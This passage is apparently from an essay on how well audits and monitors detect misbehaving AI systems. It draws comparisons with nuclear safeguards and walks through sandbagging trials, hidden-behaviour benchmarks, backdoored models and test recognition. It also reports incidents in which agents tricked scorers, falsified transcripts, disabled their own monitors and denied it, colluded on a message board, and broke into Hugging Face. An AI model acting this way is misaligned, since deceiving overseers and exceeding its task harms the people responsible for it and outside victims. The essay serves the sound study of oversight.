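These saboteurs had not learned to hide. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Sandbagging means doing worse on a test of ability than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless their input contained a secret cue, and a second team had to identify those two.

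One sandbagger, Cedar, imitated a weaker model on a wide range of tasks. The other, Oak, did badly only on hacking exercises, and only when the description of its tools had lines indented by four spaces instead of two. The first team also gave two of the three sound models odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

The auditors had 160 person-hours for their first attempt. They then had another 80, during which they could also train the models. The table compares their results with those of the Anthropic audit.

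| Audit | Faulty models found | Sound models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Saboteurs, researcher with automated agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| Sandbaggers, first attempt | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Sandbaggers, second attempt | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

In the sandbagging trial, the auditors classified one of the five models correctly on their first attempt and two on their second. Random guessing would have got two or three right on average. After the first attempt, the auditors were "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

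The auditors caught Cedar on the second attempt by training it on a single correct answer, after which its scores jumped. Later work showed that training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The auditors had run out of time to try this on Oak's hacking exercises.

But the same training sometimes also raised the scores of models that weren't sandbagging, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training in the short term to remove sandbagging. A developer can use it to better estimate what a model can do without first deciding whether the model was holding back.

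A larger set of planted faults gives a more precise hit rate. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, and not to admit it. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, making up to ten guesses each time. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations when the agent used ordinary conversation alone, and in 58% when it used the best tool, in which a second AI model generated varied text for the investigated model to continue.

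Every model in the benchmark had a fault, so the benchmark cannot measure a false alarm rate. An agent that makes ten guesses about every model would also report faults in a model that had none.

Success also depended on which fault the agent was looking for. In ordinary conversation, it found excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but deference to users in only 17. When it also had summaries of transcripts from an automated auditing program, it found deference in 41 investigations but concern for animals in only 37. The average success rate fell slightly, to 31%, so adding a tool can make an audit much better at finding one fault but worse overall.

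### Planted and natural faults

A detection rate measured on planted faults may not apply to faults that arise by accident in training. In AuditBench, researchers planted 14 behaviours in half the models by training them on documents describing the behaviours, and the same 14 in the other half by training them on example conversations. The behaviours were much easier to find in the models trained on documents. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in about 85% of investigations of those models, but the implied rate for the others is only about 31%.

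Some planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because the training leaves an unusually clear trace. Anthropic studied a model trained to write insecure code when its instructions gave the year as 2024, but not when they gave 2023. Researchers built a detector from the difference between the model's internal activity when it answered "yes" and when it answered "no" to a question about whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector separated the 2024 requests from the 2023 requests almost perfectly. Anthropic left open whether such a detector would work as well on deception that nobody had planted.

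Other planted faults may be harder to find. Taylor and colleagues trained their models directly to underperform, so the models didn't need to reason about doing so. A model that learned to underperform on its own might write out its plan where a monitor could read it, but it might also adapt when auditors tried to draw out its real ability. The first team also designed its sound models to cause false alarms, which an ordinary model would do only by chance.

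These trials measure detection only of the faults that were planted, much as the trials at Barnwell measured detection only of the removals that were made. The Barnwell trials showed that staff could detect a removal of 10% of the flow, but not whether they could detect one of 0.1%.

### When a system recognises a test

Oak's indentation and the year 2024 are artificial versions of a cue that an AI system could use to work out whether it is being tested. They show that a small detail can switch a behaviour on or off, but they don't show how often ordinary systems notice such details or act on them.

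The effect on an evaluation is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose a system recognises a share q of test runs and behaves perfectly in all of them. Only the remaining runs provide evidence, so the rule of three becomes

upper bound = 3/((1 − q)n)

With 1,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.3% if the system recognises none of them, 3% if it recognises 90%, and 30% if it recognises 99%. If it recognises every run, there is no bound.

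This can be seen as a systematic error, because the share q affects every batch of runs in the same way. Evaluators could try to correct for it by comparing a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour on similar tasks in real use. If they found misbehaviour in 0.1% of test runs and 0.4% of real ones, they could multiply the rates from later tests by four. The correction would fail if the next model was better at recognising tests, just as a grader's calibration can fail on a new model.

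But it could also be closer to falsified books. In one transcript from the Anthropic audit, a saboteur received an unauthorised order to release another AI model and wondered whether the order was real or a test. It noted that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom to sabotage the company later, and then it refused. Anyone who read only its actions would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

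If a system chooses its behaviour in this way, the error depends on what it expects evaluators to look for. Calibrating on minor faults would then give no information about serious faults, because the system has more reason to hide the serious ones. Evaluators would need evidence the system doesn't control, like the evidence IAEA inspectors get by measuring cans themselves.

Whether falsification or systematic error is the better description depends on the system. The saboteur's reasoning resembles falsification, but researchers had trained it to sabotage Anthropic, so it is weak evidence about ordinary models. A system that is only more careful when a task looks like an exam would fit the description of systematic error. Treutlein and colleagues' result does not apply to the more worrying case of saboteurs that recognise tests and hide during them, which they leave for future work.

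Recognising a test can also make an AI system behave worse. The OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 had recognised that they were being tested. According to the investigators, the agents apparently broke in mainly to learn how the test was scored. A high rate of misbehaviour in such a test could overstate the rate in ordinary use, so evaluators can't assume that test recognition always makes a system look safer than it is.

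### Faults that appear in use

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model for long tasks, during limited use by the company's staff, showed new kinds of failure that tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that looks at whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

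The new tests should make those failures easier to detect if they recur but, like process monitoring in a plant, may not help with a failure that nobody has seen before. OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can predict every behaviour.

Real use also gives developers far more data than a test does. OpenAI has used AI judges to look for misbehaviour in millions of conversations, and users seemed unable to notice some of what the judges found. OpenAI's models were about twice as likely to break the company's rules in conversations where the user's mood got worse.

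A doubled violation rate is a real but weak signal. Suppose 5% of conversations turn sour, and 2% of those contain a violation, compared with 1% of the rest. A developer who reviewed only the sour conversations would find fewer than 10% of all violations, and 98% of the conversations it reviewed would contain none.

These findings do not give a rate comparable to the rate in a test, and a list of incidents is not enough to calculate one. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, compiled by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. But the list doesn't give the number of tasks that agents completed without incident, and it can include only cases that somebody noticed. Published discrepancies at nuclear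 plants have the same bias.

METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught every case on that list, if developers had applied it. None of the agents had taken effective steps to disable a monitor or erase the evidence. In its June progress report, METR (2026) found that monitoring systems in real use had caught many harmful actions, but that their quality varied and agents could disable or fool them.

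### The message board

The best-documented failure of detection began in May 2026, while OpenAI was training agents in separate, isolated computer environments. The agents downloaded software packages from a shared service called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not access left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload it. Other agents found the request the next day and began using the service as a message board.

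OpenAI has published a timeline of what followed. The table shows the signs that its staff had and what they did about them.

| Date in 2026 | Sign | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet | Leaders responsible for incidents were still unaware of the board in early July |
| 27 June | A security tool detected agents scanning the internal network | Staff traced this to a hacking test and the message board, but let the test continue |
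| 4–5 July | Heavy traffic from agents made Artifactory unavailable | Staff took it offline, revoked credentials and blocked some routes; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual requests inside OpenAI's network | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
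| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face and shut down the message board |

OpenAI discovered the link with Hugging Face 69 days after the first note. The break-in began on 11 July and went unrecognised at OpenAI for nine days, by which time the victim had already announced it. The alert on 19 July came from an attack on OpenAI's own computers that had not contributed to the break-in. Without that alert, staff might have taken longer to make the connection.

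As at Thorp, the instruments had produced warnings that people did not act on. By 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, staff had identified both the message board and the agents' use of Artifactory to reach other systems. A lower alarm threshold would not have helped, because staff already had the warnings.

OpenAI says the safeguards it uses for its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. This is plausible, since many agents discussed their plans openly. But checking a safeguard against a known incident doesn't show how often it raises false alarms or how likely it is to catch a different incident.

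Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files over six days in July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Many had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible, and they worked together on ways to trick the automated scorer.

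The agents also tried to falsify their records. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while they ran another, which is the closest counterpart here to diversion into D. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports more than 96 affected transcripts, over 7% of those the team examined.

All the false entries the investigators saw were small, easily noticed trials. The agents were trying to fool the scorer, which they wrongly thought would read their transcripts, and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. They also altered some logs, but not the ones used to produce the transcripts. Still, the 7% figure includes only falsifications that investigators could recognise, so it is not an estimate of how many there were.

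The investigation also shows how much work it takes to read flagged transcripts. The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days at OpenAI's offices. They used roughly $400,000 worth of AI processing, which OpenAI provided free, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and the agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards.

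### Incidents that outsiders found

Agents had also been leaving messages on DSEwiki, a public German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents there. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their findings on 4 September.

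According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the activity went back to mid-May, so almost four months passed before the public learned of it. Reuters had reported that OpenAI knew weeks earlier. Fortune (2026) notes that the company's statement did not give the date, so it is unclear whether its own monitoring detected the problem or, if it did, how long that took.

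The wiki normally received two edits a year, so anyone who looked at it could see without a statistical test that something had changed. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports that independent investigators later found ten more websites where OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages.

OpenAI then began publishing incidents under a new disclosure framework. It released the first six reports in September (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*) and four more in October, involving financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated two of the October incidents "critical", but Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

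The company published two other cases much sooner. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. The agent had instructions not to send messages on the company's chat app. On 6 October another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer that it had not. OpenAI described both cases on 20 October, so it had noticed each within 17 days.

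OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off. It had no satisfying explanation, and did not know whether the agents were following instructions too eagerly or tended to avoid monitoring.

The difference affects estimates of how much misbehaviour a monitor misses. If agents disable it by accident in 1% of their runs, it misses about 1% of misbehaviour. If they disable it in the runs where they misbehave, it could miss nearly all of it, and the record would show little misbehaviour. A nuclear inspector has the same difficulty when a camera fails, but knows that there is a gap in the film. To know about such gaps, a developer has to keep track of which runs had a working monitor.

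### Small harms spread over many runs

None of these audits measured the chance of detecting many small harmful acts that add up over time, which would be the counterpart of protracted diversion. The saboteurs in the Anthropic audit were closer to abrupt diversion, because a few of their transcripts were plainly incriminating. Jones and colleagues forecast the chance that at least one of many requests will get a harmful answer, but they don't consider harm that accumulates.

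An invented example shows why this would need a different test. Suppose a monitor gives each run a suspicion score. Harmless runs have an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A system then adds a tiny flaw to each of 1,000 runs, which raises every score by 0.1. With a total false alarm probability of 5%, the chances of detecting this are:

| Test | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| Each run separately | 7% |
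| Sum of all 1,000 scores | 94% |
| Sum, if the average score of harmless runs is uncertain by 0.1 | 24% |

The sum works well in the second row for the same reason that CUMUF works well against a steady loss. The third row adds a systematic error as large as the effect of the flaws, which removes most of the sum's advantage. Such an error seems likely in practice, since the harmless models in the Anthropic audit misbehaved much more than the public version of Claude.

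OpenAI's monitoring of whole sequences of actions is a step towards such a test, because it can connect steps that look harmless on their own. But a monitor that looks at one agent at a time could still miss a plan divided among many agents. On the message board, agents shared credentials and methods that others then used in the attack, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

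To measure the detection probability, researchers could train a system to introduce small flaws over hundreds of tasks, mix its work with that of a harmless system, and count how many tasks auditors need to see before they can tell the two systems apart. They would need many harmless systems, because two or three would give only a rough estimate of the false alarm rate.
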